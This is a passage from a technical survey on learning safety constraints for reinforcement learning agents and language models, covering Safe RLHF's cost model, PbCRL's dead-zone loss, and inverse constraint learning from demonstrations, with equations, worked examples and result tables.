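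Asking users about imagined states helped in a navigation task with a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training and in the upper right, close to it, during testing. Agents that learned from real behaviour in the training arena found the goal quickly, stopped exploring and never learned about the trap. With ReQueST, users had already been asked about imagined states in and around the trap, and the resulting agent avoided it completely, although it did not always reach the goal. In Car Racing, the ReQueST agent also collected considerably more reward than agents that learned from random or reward-seeking trajectories. Both experiments used simulated users.

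Avoiding real danger in this way requires a good model of the dynamics. Leike and Reddy note that such models are hard to obtain for complex visual environments, and that there is a trade-off between realistic and informative queries. The difficulty is greatest in the dangerous situations where the method is supposed to help. A model trained only on safe demonstrations has no data on skids or collisions, so the user may label accidents that could not happen and never see the ones that could.

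## Learning costs from pairwise comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two things is safer than to say how unsafe either one is. An annotator may not know what number to give reckless overtaking, but can usually tell that it was worse than braking late. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, gives this as the advantage of comparisons over numerical scores. Comparisons can also show that a pile-up is worse than a scrape, even though both would be labelled "unsafe".

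Researchers usually turn comparisons into numbers with the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Here the score of a trajectory $\tau$ is its total learned cost, $\hat C(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c(s_t,a_t)$, and a lower score is better:

$$P(\tau_1\text{ judged safer than }\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

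The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two costs are the same. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{pair}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_{\text{worse}})-\hat C(\tau_{\text{safer}})\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the annotators' choices. Since each total is a sum over steps, fitting the comparisons also produces a cost for each step. But the choices only say something about totals, so the credit-assignment problem remains.

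### The missing zero point

Suppose two trajectories have learned costs of $-1$ and 2. The difference is 3, so the model predicts that annotators will call the first one safer with probability $\sigma(3)$, or about 0.95. Costs of 9 and 12 have the same difference, so they give the same prediction and the same loss. With a budget of 0, however, one trajectory is acceptable in the first case and neither is in the second.

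This holds for any number of items. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, note that adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so statisticians usually impose an extra condition when estimating the scores. Requiring the scores to add up to zero, for example, would set a zero point that has nothing to do with safety. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough of them, the estimate approaches the true reward only up to an additive constant.

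In reward learning, adding a constant to every trajectory's reward is mostly harmless because it does not change which policy is best. In a constrained problem, however, a constant added to the cost affects which policies are allowed. On undiscounted episodes of 1,000 steps, a constant error of 0.01 per step changes the total cost by 10, half of a budget of 20.

The problem is worse for language models because annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that the likelihood then depends only on differences within a prompt, so the unknown constant can be different for every prompt. A cost model might correctly rank the answers to a question about explosives and the answers to a question about cooking, but its cost for the safest explosives answer could still be higher or lower than its cost for the most dangerous cooking answer.

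A constraint therefore needs some absolute information, most simply a label of safe or unsafe. When all trajectories come from one task and have the same length, only the threshold between safe and unsafe is missing, so in principle a few labels near it would be enough. For a language model, the labels have to cover many different prompts.

### How Safe RLHF supplies the zero

The best-known method of this kind is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024; first released in 2023). It modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses and then fine-tune a language model to produce responses with higher rewards. A single overall comparison combines helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is more harmless, so annotators who have to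 pick one winner must decide for themselves how to weigh the two.

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label each response, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

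Let $x$ be the prompt, $y^+$ the more harmful of two responses and $y^-$ the less harmful one. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a response with an unsafe label and $-1$ for one with a safe label. The cost loss is

$$L_C=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^+)-C(x,y^-)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s^+C(x,y^+)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s^-C(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues derive these two terms from the Bradley-Terry model by imagining a response with a cost of 0, on the boundary between safe and unsafe. A safety label is then a comparison with this imaginary response.

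These terms distinguish the two pairs of costs in the earlier example. If the first item is safe and the second unsafe, costs of $-1$ and 2 give a loss of 0.49. Costs of 9 and 12 give a loss of 9.05, nearly all of it from the safe item's cost of 9.

Ideally, no response would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily ensure this for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead, and adjust a Lagrange multiplier as the language model trains. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses the same relaxation for the same reason. Because safe responses have negative costs here, very safe ones can offset harmful ones in the average, which can't happen when every cost is 0 or 1. For example, nine responses with a cost of $-3$ and one with a cost of 20 average $-0.7$, which satisfies a limit of 0.

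### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model that is small and weak by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They ran three rounds of data collection and training. In each round, they generated three to six responses per prompt with the latest model, had crowdworkers annotate them, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with adversarial prompts and added the successful ones to the data.

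Each round produced between 30,000 and 34,000 pairs of responses. In the first round, 44 per cent of the pairs contained two unsafe responses. By the third, 6 per cent did, and 83 per cent contained two safe ones.

The cost models were less accurate than the final results might suggest. On test data, they ranked about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the annotators in every round. They labelled 96 per cent of responses correctly as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85 per cent in the later two. Some of these errors reflect disagreement among the crowdworkers, who agreed with one another on 66.5 per cent of safety judgements and 69 per cent of helpfulness judgements. Asking about safety and helpfulness separately did increase agreement, which was 61.7 per cent when crowdworkers made a single overall comparison.

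In the human evaluation, crowdworkers flagged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, and 2.45 per cent of the model's responses after three rounds. People also rated the final model more helpful in head-to-head comparisons. Dai and colleagues wrote evaluation prompts for the same 14 harm categories, then added public prompts and a held-out tenth of their own adversarial prompts. The drop is therefore good evidence about the kinds of harm the annotators had in mind, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

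To test whether a method that already has safety labels also needs comparisons, Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less than with the full cost model, which suggests that the comparisons add useful information about degrees of harm. They also tried seven fixed penalty weights in place of the multiplier. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate ones gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

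### Later criticism of the cost model

Most of Safe RLHF's successors still train a cost model on harmlessness comparisons but change other parts of the method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes methods that replace the limit on average cost with a stricter statistical one, and another that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. Its own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. One of the stricter methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), trains its cost model with the Bradley-Terry loss and omits Safe RLHF's extra terms for widening margins, but still treats 0 as the boundary between safe and unsafe. If the omitted terms include the safety signs, the loss does not determine where 0 lies.

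*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that when annotators compare two harmless responses, the loss forces the cost model to give one of them a higher cost. It lists responses that experts considered safe but that Safe RLHF's cost model marked as unsafe. Two of them scored 0.80 and 0.70 under that model, but 0.05 and 0.35 under the paper's own cost model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. According to the paper, Safe RLHF's model penalises certain terms heavily regardless of how the response uses them.

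The false alarms do occur, but the loss does not make them unavoidable. Costs of $-5$ and $-2$ rank two safe responses and keep both below zero. However, the comparison term pushes the less safe response's cost up while the label term pushes it down, and a model that already misclassifies one response in seven could easily give that response a cost above zero. By the third round, most pairs contained two safe responses, so this conflict affected most of the data. The remedy, a supervised cost model without comparisons, resembles the classifier that did poorly in Dai and colleagues' test. The two papers used different models and data, so it is unclear whether better labels can replace comparisons altogether.

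### Why correct rankings can hide a broken budget

Safety labels set the zero point of the costs but not their size. The Bradley-Terry model infers the gap between two trajectories' costs from how consistently annotators choose between them. If they call one trajectory worse 73 per cent of the time, the gap should be 1, and at 95 per cent it should be 3. If they always make the same choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the final gap depends on the network and when training stops, and may not reflect the harm done. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends comparing items with fairly close rewards, because the estimates become unstable when the choice is nearly certain.

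*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, by Li, Ruan and Geng, argues that a standard Bradley-Terry model understates the average cost in robot tasks. According to the paper, the model produces a roughly symmetric distribution of costs, whereas robots' costs are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very bad trajectories account for much of the total. A robot that hits an obstacle is often still among obstacles a moment later and hits more of them.

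For example, suppose the budget is 20 unsafe steps per episode, and a policy takes 12 in each of nine episodes and 120 in the tenth. The mean is 22.8, so the policy exceeds the budget. Suppose also that the learned cost, with its boundary at 0, is $-1$ for each of the nine safe episodes and 4 for the unsafe one. It ranks every pair correctly and puts every episode on the correct side of the boundary, but its mean is $-0.5$. The policy therefore appears to be within budget, and the Lagrange multiplier falls.

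The error can also go the other way. If five episodes have 10 unsafe steps and five have 21, the true mean is 15.5, well within the budget. With the same learned costs of $-1$ and 4, the learned mean is 1.5, and the multiplier rises unnecessarily. A ranking loss underestimates the average cost when the worst trajectories are much worse than the labels indicate, so the argument depends on the heavy tail.

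### The dead zone

Li and colleagues' method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), collects comparisons between trajectories and a safe or unsafe label for each one. As in Safe RLHF, it treats the label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory on the boundary. The probability that a trajectory is safe is then $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$, and with $\epsilon=1$ for a safe label and $\epsilon=0$ for an unsafe one the safety loss is

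$$L_{\text{safe}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\epsilon\log\sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)+(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)\big)\Big].$$

The policy must keep the expected learned cost at or below 0, and the labels already reflect the true budget, so the designers don't need to know it.

PbCRL changes only the part for unsafe trajectories. Instead of encouraging their cost to exceed 0, it encourages the cost to exceed a positive number $\delta$:

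$$L^{\text{DZ}}_{\text{safe}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\epsilon\log\sigma\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)+(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big)\Big].$$

The interval between 0 and $\delta$ is the *dead zone*. (The full training loss also contains $L_{\text{pair}}$ and a term that rewards variation in the learned costs.)

For an unsafe trajectory, the derivative with respect to $\hat C$ is $-\sigma(-\hat C)$ under the ordinary loss and $-\sigma(\delta-\hat C)$ under the dead-zone loss. At $\hat C=1$ with $\delta=1$, these are $-0.27$ and $-0.50$, so gradient descent raises the cost almost twice as fast with the dead zone. Li and colleagues prove by induction that, from the same starting cost and with the same learning rate below 4, the dead-zone loss gives every unsafe trajectory a higher cost after every step. They conclude that it also gives the distribution of learned costs a heavier right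 tail than the ordinary loss does.

A heavier tail than the baseline's is not necessarily a correct one, because the theorem compares two learned distributions with each other and not with the true one. Its conclusion would hold even if the dead zone raised the learned cost of every unsafe trajectory by the same amount, without separating the worst ones from the rest. The loss does something close to this. Substituting $\hat C=\hat C'+\delta$ for an unsafe trajectory turns the dead-zone term into $\log\sigma(\hat C')$, which is the ordinary term. A trajectory with 21 unsafe steps and one with 120 get the same extra push if their current learned costs are equal.

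Moving the unsafe episode up by 1 in the first example raises the mean from $-0.5$ to $-0.4$, which still hides the broken budget. The shift would have to exceed 5 to reveal it. In the second example a shift of 1 raises the mean from 1.5 to 2.0 and makes an overcautious constraint stricter. How large $\delta$ should be thus depends on how bad the unsafe trajectories really are, and the labels don't contain this information. (The proof also treats each trajectory's cost as a number that can move freely. In practice the trajectories share one network, and the comparison loss acts on it as well.)

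### PbCRL's results

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with RLSF, which learns binary costs from safety labels, and with PPO-BT, their adaptation of Safe RLHF's cost learning to robots. They also trained PPO-Lagrangian on the true cost. The table gives mean reward and mean true cost over five runs on three navigation tasks and three walking or running tasks.

| Task (budget) | Known cost: reward / cost | PPO-BT: reward / cost | PbCRL: reward / cost | RLSF: reward / cost |
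|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.50 / 20.70 | 24.26 / 26.97 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 5.78 / 8.20 |
| Push (35) | 4.77 / 36.17 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.07 / 20.05 |
| Button (40) | 8.96 / 38.25 | 9.01 / 50.78 | 8.73 / 37.51 | −2.01 / 4.26 |
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.82 | 2,494 / 5.58 | 2,367 / 4.66 | 2,084 / 3.26 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.88 | 2,807 / 4.91 | 2,659 / 4.62 | 2,415 / 3.66 |
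| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.03 | 5,948 / 5.89 | 5,247 / 4.85 | 4,816 / 4.05 |

PbCRL kept the mean true cost under budget on all six tasks. PPO-BT exceeded the budget by 20 to 35 per cent on the navigation tasks, and this was hard to see from its learned costs. On Button the mean learned cost was $-0.51$, just inside the limit of 0, while the true cost was 50.78 against a budget of 40. On the walking and running tasks PPO-BT came much closer to meeting the budget, and on Walker2d it stayed within budget and earned more reward than PbCRL. This difference between tasks fits the argument about tails, since a collision can lead to further collisions in a way that briefly exceeding a speed limit may not.

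All the methods with learned costs got some help from their training data that designers without a true cost wouldn't have. A script used the true cost and the true budget to generate the comparisons and labels, with 20,000 queries for each method. PbCRL used 18,000 of its queries before policy training, on trajectories from a PPO-Lagrangian agent. In this paper, such an agent trains on the true cost, so designers without one wouldn't have this source of trajectories.

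To test whether the learned distributions resembled the true one, Li and colleagues measured the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. On Goal, the distance was 16.8 for PbCRL, 42.7 for PPO-BT and 68.1 for RLSF. In the same order, the distances were 20.3, 36.5 and 82.4 on Push, and 44.3, 78.8 and 165.5 on Button. In each task, methods with smaller distances finished closer to the budget.

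These figures support the claim that PbCRL's costs are closer to the true costs overall. But the distance is measured over the whole distribution, so a method can reduce it by getting the average or the spread right while still getting the tail wrong. The distance also depends on the scale of the costs, and the paper describes normalising them only for its plots.

The tests with different values of $\delta$ give more information about the tail. The table lists the 2-Wasserstein distance and the mean true cost.

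| $\delta$ | Goal (budget 20): distance / cost | Push (budget 35): distance / cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 / 28.05 | 36.1 / 42.50 |
| 0.1 | 33.5 / 27.46 | 35.8 / 40.26 |
| 1 | 16.8 / 18.50 | 20.3 / 34.86 |
| 2 | 29.1 / 16.49 | 23.6 / 30.91 |

Increasing $\delta$ from 1 to 2 moved the learned distribution further from the true one and made the policies too cautious, so a heavier tail helped only up to a point. A $\delta$ of 1 worked best on both tasks, which is encouraging, but finding this value required the true cost.

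Classification accuracy would have been a poor guide for choosing $\delta$. On Goal, it stayed between 84 and 88 per cent for all four values of $\delta$, while the true cost ranged from 28.05 to 16.49. On Button, PPO-BT's cost model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's (82 against 80 per cent), but PPO-BT's policy was much less safe.

A simpler remedy would be to train PPO-BT with a stricter budget. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal, with budgets of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. They report that the true cost fell but the balance of reward and safety was worse than PbCRL's. They also object that designers who have only preference labels don't know the true budget and so can't choose a stricter one. This is right for a budget in units of the true cost, but designers could still lower the limit on the learned cost from 0 to, say, $-1$. They would have to guess how far to lower it, much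 as they have to guess $\delta$.

### Why RLSF does so much worse here

RLSF's results look very different from those in its own paper, where its reward on Point Goal was 24.7 and its cost was 35.1. One reason is the budget for that task, which was 40 there and is 20 here. But the budget for Push was 35 in both papers, and RLSF's reward on that task still fell from 2.7 to 1.1 and its cost from 30.5 to 20.1.

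The main difference is probably segment length. On Goal and Push, Chirra and colleagues gave RLSF a label for every step because longer segments produced too many false alarms. Li and colleagues limited every method to 20,000 queries and attributed RLSF's poor results to labels on whole trajectories.

The learned costs support this explanation. On Goal, RLSF's final policy had a mean learned cost of 89.5 and a mean true cost of 8.2, which implies at least 81 false alarms per episode. Because the learned cost was more than four times the budget, the multiplier would tend to keep rising even though the true cost was already well below the budget.

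The comparison therefore shows that RLSF works badly on these tasks with sparse labels, but not that PbCRL would beat it if both had a label for every step. Still, a limit of 20,000 queries is a much more realistic test for designers who rely on people for labels.

### Comparisons from people who disagree

Li and colleagues list PbCRL's assumption that feedback is free of noise and inconsistencies among its limitations, but they did test how wrong preference labels affect the learned costs. On Goal, the distance from the true distribution rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 24.5 with 5 per cent noise, 36.8 with 10 per cent and 82.8 with 30 per cent. PPO-BT's distance rose more slowly, from 42.7 to 79.6, so PbCRL had lost its advantage at the highest noise level. The test measured only the learned distributions, not how far the resulting policies would have exceeded their budgets.

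Human annotators may well be this noisy. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on 66.5 per cent of safety judgements. If each judgement had two possible answers and the crowdworkers made mistakes independently, that would mean each was wrong about 21 per cent of the time, which is between the two highest noise levels in the test.

In the same test, on a simulated road with a blocked lane, PbCRL and PPO-BT were almost equally far from the true cost distribution when the labels were clean, at 5.9 and 6.0. Yet Li and colleagues report that PPO-BT exceeded its budget in the driving tasks while PbCRL stayed below it. A better match to the overall cost distribution is therefore unlikely to explain why PbCRL stayed below its budget on that road and PPO-BT did not.

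PbCRL has had one trial on real human comparisons. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on the Safe RLHF data and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge the responses. PbCRL had a win rate of 82.1 per cent on harmlessness, compared with 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF. On helpfulness, the rates were 80.7 and 79.4 per cent. The average learned costs were nearly identical, at $-3.03$ and $-2.97$, and Li and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

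## Inferring costs from demonstrations

Safety labels and comparisons both need someone to judge the agent's behaviour. Designers who lack these judgements may still have recordings of people doing the job safely, such as hours of careful driving. *Inverse constraint learning* uses such demonstrations to infer the constraints the expert obeyed. It assumes that if an expert passes up behaviour that would earn more reward, a constraint probably forbids it.

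*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) considers alternatives that start from a state on the expert's trajectory, take different actions for a few steps, and then continue in the best safe way. It proves that if such an alternative earns more reward than the expert earned from the same state, at least one of the new steps must break the constraint. Otherwise the alternative would be both safe and better than the expert's trajectory, which is assumed to be the best safe one. The proof also assumes a known reward and an exact model of the environment. It doesn't identify which of the new steps is unsafe, so the method has the same credit-assignment problem as learning from labelled segments.

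An expert may also pass up reward for reasons unrelated to safety, such as habit. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) note that the learned constraint then rules out some safe states too.

### An unexplained detour

In a simple example, a robot moves across a three-by-three grid from the middle of the left column to the middle of the right column, and each move gives it a reward of −1. It may enter each cell only once and make at most four moves, which leaves seven routes. The direct route through the centre takes two moves, and the other six take four. The expert takes the route along the top row.

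Maximum-likelihood constraint inference, which Scobee and Sastry introduced in 2019, looks for the forbidden cells that make such behaviour most probable. It assumes that the expert picks among the permitted trajectories, with a probability that grows exponentially with their reward. If $F$ is the set of forbidden cells and $R(\tau)$ the total reward of a trajectory that avoids them, then

$$P(\tau\mid F)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(F)},\qquad Z(F)=\sum_{\tau'\text{ avoids }F}e^{R(\tau')}.$$

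A trajectory that enters $F$ has probability 0.

If no cell is forbidden, the direct route has a weight of $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and each of the others $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. The expert's detour has a probability of 7 per cent. Forbidding the centre removes five of the seven routes and raises that probability to 50 per cent, while forbidding the middle cell of the bottom row raises it to only 10 per cent. Forbidding the centre is therefore the best single explanation of the detour.

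On larger grids there are too many combinations of cells to test. The usual shortcut is a greedy search, which repeatedly forbids the cell that raises the likelihood most, until the gain falls below a threshold. It considers only unvisited cells, because forbidding a visited one would make a demonstration impossible. In our example, the search would next forbid a cell in the bottom row, leaving the expert's route as the only one, with a probability of 100 per cent. The logarithm of the likelihood rises by 1.9 in the first step and 0.7 in the second, so the search stops after the centre cell if the threshold is 1, but if the threshold is 0.5 it also forbids a bottom cell that may be harmless. We can't tell from one demonstration whether the expert avoided the bottom row or just picked one of two equally good detours.

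### Experts with different aims

The search above assumes that the designers know the reward and that all the experts share it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its method, MOCI, assumes several types of expert, each with its own preferences, and one set of forbidden states for all of them. It estimates which type probably produced each trajectory, refits the reward weights of each type, and then runs the greedy search on all the trajectories together.

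In one test, MOCI was given ten trajectories from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. Neither expert could enter water. MOCI correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles that neither expert had visited. More demonstrations reduced these errors, and larger grids with the same 20 demonstrations slightly increased them.

On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI recovered the constraint with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an older maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for a neural one. But separating the types of expert contributed little to this advantage. When Shah and colleagues treated all the trajectories as coming from a single type, the error was 0.0267, against 0.0233 with two types, and the standard deviation over 50 runs was above 0.03 in both cases. Most of the advantage must come from something else, perhaps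 from fitting the reward weights to the data.

### Neural networks instead of cells

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has no list of cells to test. Malik and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced the forbidden set with a neural network $\phi(s,a)$, which gives the probability that the constraint permits an action in a state. The learned cost is $1-\phi(s,a)$. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, write the resulting likelihood as

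$$P(\tau\mid\phi)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}\prod_t\phi(s_t,a_t)}{Z_\phi},$$

where $Z_\phi$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\nabla\sum_t\log\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P(\cdot\mid\phi)}\Big[\nabla\sum_t\log\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The first term raises $\phi$ on the steps the expert took, and the second lowers it on the steps a reward-seeking agent would take under the current constraint. The terms cancel in states that both visit equally often, which leaves a cost on steps that would increase reward but that the expert avoided.

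To estimate the second term, the algorithm trains a policy to maximise reward under the current cost and collects the policy's trajectories. It then updates $\phi$ and repeats. Zhang and colleagues object that this exploration can violate the true constraint, since early policies act before the algorithm has learned what to avoid.

Papadopoulos and Vouros also criticise the product in the likelihood. A single step with $\phi$ near 0 makes the whole trajectory look infeasible, which can make the agent too cautious. The model can also make the opposite error and favour a risky, high-reward trajectory, because a doubtful step with $\phi=0.5$ only halves the trajectory's weight, while one extra unit of reward multiplies it by 2.7.

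### The multi-task game

Kim and colleagues (2023) present constraint inference as a game between a policy and a cost classifier. Yang and Sibai's account of it has an inner and an outer problem. The inner problem is an ordinary constrained policy search under the current learned cost $\hat c$:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\hat c}(\pi)\le\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is a budget that the designers choose. In the outer problem, the classifier looks for the cost that best separates the learned policy from the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

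$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\;J_c(\hat\pi)-J_c(\pi_E).$$

On our grid, the first policy has no cost to avoid, so it drives through the centre. The classifier then gives the centre a high cost, and in the next round the policy has to take a detour. If it goes along the top row, it matches the expert and the process ends. If it goes along the bottom row, the classifier gives that row a high cost too, even though it may be safe.

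Kim and colleagues' remedy is to use demonstrations from several tasks. Each task has its own reward and its own policy, but all of them share one cost, and the classifier maximises the sum of the differences over all tasks. Suppose a second expert makes deliveries along the bottom row. A cost on that row would force the second policy to avoid it, and then only an expert would still be driving there. The classifier would do better by removing the cost. The centre keeps its cost, because neither expert goes through it. (Which set of states the game recovers in general is a question for the next section.)

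If the designers can ask for more demonstrations, they can choose the most informative tasks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) fits a Gaussian process to the demonstrations collected so far. This statistical model estimates the constraint at every point, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The algorithm draws several plausible constraints from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It then chooses a start and a goal for which the shortest safe path should touch the boundary near that point, and requests a demonstration of that task.

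They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with three obstacle shapes. The learned constraints classified 99.96, 100 and 99.56 per cent of test points correctly, compared with 97.88, 99.12 and 94.92 per cent when starts and goals were chosen at random. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.19 and 94.23 per cent. The random method made most of its additional errors near the edges of the obstacles, where a planner minimising path length is likely to go. But the demonstrations came from an optimiser with access to the true constraint, and the learner had access to the robot's dynamics. People often leave more room than they need, so their paths would give less information about where the boundary is.

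### When the reward is unknown

Lindner and colleagues developed CoCoRL for designers who don't know what reward the experts were pursuing, and so can't infer costs from the reward the experts passed up. The method relies on expected cost being linear in a policy's occupancy. Suppose two demonstrated policies have true expected costs of 10 and 20, and the budget is 25. An agent that follows the first policy in half of its episodes and the second in the other half has an expected cost of 15, and no mixture of the two can have an expected cost above 20. Under any cost function, if every demonstrated policy is within budget, every mixture of them is too, so the designers don't need to know the cost either.

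CoCoRL therefore restricts a new policy to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours, which Papadopoulos and Vouros describe as a convex safe set. Designers can maximise any reward within this set. The method is conservative because it excludes all behaviour outside the set, including behaviour that is safe.

Expected reward, like expected cost, is a sum over occupancy, so the best mixture of policies earns no more than the best single policy in it. A new policy can do better only if the cost depends on a few features of the situation, such as speed and distance to other cars. The new policy then has to match only a mixture's averages of these features, and many different policies have the same averages. Mixtures are also useful in a new environment where none of the original policies is possible.

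### What unsafe demonstrations add

Safe demonstrations contain no violations, so all the methods above have to infer where violations would occur. Some designers also have recordings of behaviour they know is unsafe. SafeDICE (Jang et al., 2023) combines such recordings with a larger unlabelled set and is designed to imitate only the safe behaviour in the unlabelled set.

The principle is subtraction. Let $\rho_U$ be the occupancy in the unlabelled recordings, $\rho_N$ the occupancy in the unsafe ones, and $\alpha$ the share of the unlabelled recordings that are unsafe. If unsafe behaviour is the same in both sets, the safe part has the occupancy

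$$\rho_{\text{safe}}=\frac{\rho_U-\alpha\rho_N}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose a quarter of the unlabelled recordings are unsafe. If sharp turns make up 5 per cent of the steps in the unlabelled set and 20 per cent in the unsafe set, subtracting a quarter of 20 per cent from 5 per cent leaves zero, so all the sharp turns in the unlabelled set came from unsafe driving. If they made up 10 per cent of both sets, they would also make up 10 per cent of the safe part, and the agent would have no reason to avoid them. The unsafe recordings thus help to distinguish dangerous behaviour from behaviour that is merely common. They don't help identify kinds of violation that they don't contain, and the subtraction by itself gives a policy to imitate, not a cost function that could be used on another task.

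ICSDICE, by Quan and colleagues (2024), learns a constraint from one set of expert trajectories and another of mixed quality, with no safety labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, it constructs behaviour that would get more reward than the expert's and uses that behaviour to locate unsafe regions. The agent doesn't have to explore during training. However, the data must include recordings of policies that might break the constraint, and collecting these is hard to justify when violations are dangerous.

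### Imagining the violations instead

Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), learns a constraint from safe demonstrations alone and generates the unsafe behaviour with a dynamics model fitted to the expert's transitions. Starting from a state in a demonstration, it adds random noise to the expert's next 24 actions and predicts where the altered actions would lead. If their estimated total reward, including what the agent could still earn afterwards, is higher than the estimate for the expert's own actions, they probably break the constraint. Training then pushes their average cost above a positive margin.

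A second part of the training loss uses the expert's own steps. It is based on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution of a constrained problem. Leaving the dynamics aside, they require

$$\nabla r=\lambda\nabla c,\qquad c\le0,\qquad\lambda\ge0,\qquad\lambda c=0.$$

Any small change that would increase the expert's reward must violate the constraint. The multiplier $\lambda$ can be positive only where the expert is on the constraint boundary. CF-KKT penalises learned costs that violate these conditions on the demonstrations, and also discourages costs that place the expert far inside the safe region.

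On five simulated robot tasks, between 92 and 100 per cent of the imagined trajectories that CF-KKT selected contained a real violation. With only the imagined-trajectory part of the loss, the learned cost ranked safe and unsafe states fairly well but rejected every transition in a separate set of recordings. With only the KKT part, it accepted too many transitions on four of the five tasks and ranked states no better than chance on most of them. With both parts, the share of accepted transitions differed from the true share by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 points for the imagined trajectories alone and 23 for the KKT part alone. As with pairwise comparisons, a good ranking did not determine the cost's zero point, which the safe demonstrations helped to set here.

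Zhang and colleagues also compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE in four mazes, measuring the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe regions as their intersection divided by their union. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. For every method, they marked the 15 per cent of positions with the highest cost as unsafe, so the score measures how well a method ranks positions, not how well it chooses the boundary between safe and unsafe. When a planner used the learned constraints, it spent 4 to 9 per cent of time steps in truly unsafe positions with CF-KKT and 14 to 21 per cent with ICSDICE.

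On the robot tasks, CF-KKT had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE. The largest improvement was on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, where CF-KKT had 2.8 violations per 1,000 steps, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE, but its reward was lower, at 1,130 compared with 1,257. On a two-legged robot with a speed limit, CF-KKT still had 74.3 violations per 1,000 steps.

Zhang and colleagues' method learns the constraint without unsafe data, but to train the robot policies they still used 200,000 recorded transitions from suboptimal behaviour, after removing those that the learned cost marked as unsafe. The method also requires the reward's gradients, which describe how the reward changes with small changes in state and action. When they replaced the reward with a neural network trained only to predict its values, violations on the HalfCheetah task rose from 54.3 to 133.5. Training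 the network to match the true reward's gradients as well reduced violations to 51.1, but designers who don't know the reward don't have those gradients.

Inferring a constraint takes much less data when the designers already know its form and need to estimate only a number. A simpler version of the method estimated HalfCheetah's position limit as $-2.98$ from a single trajectory, close to the true limit of $-3$. For a four-legged robot with the same true limit, the estimate was $-2.05$, which is safe but too strict.

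### Is a separate cost necessary?

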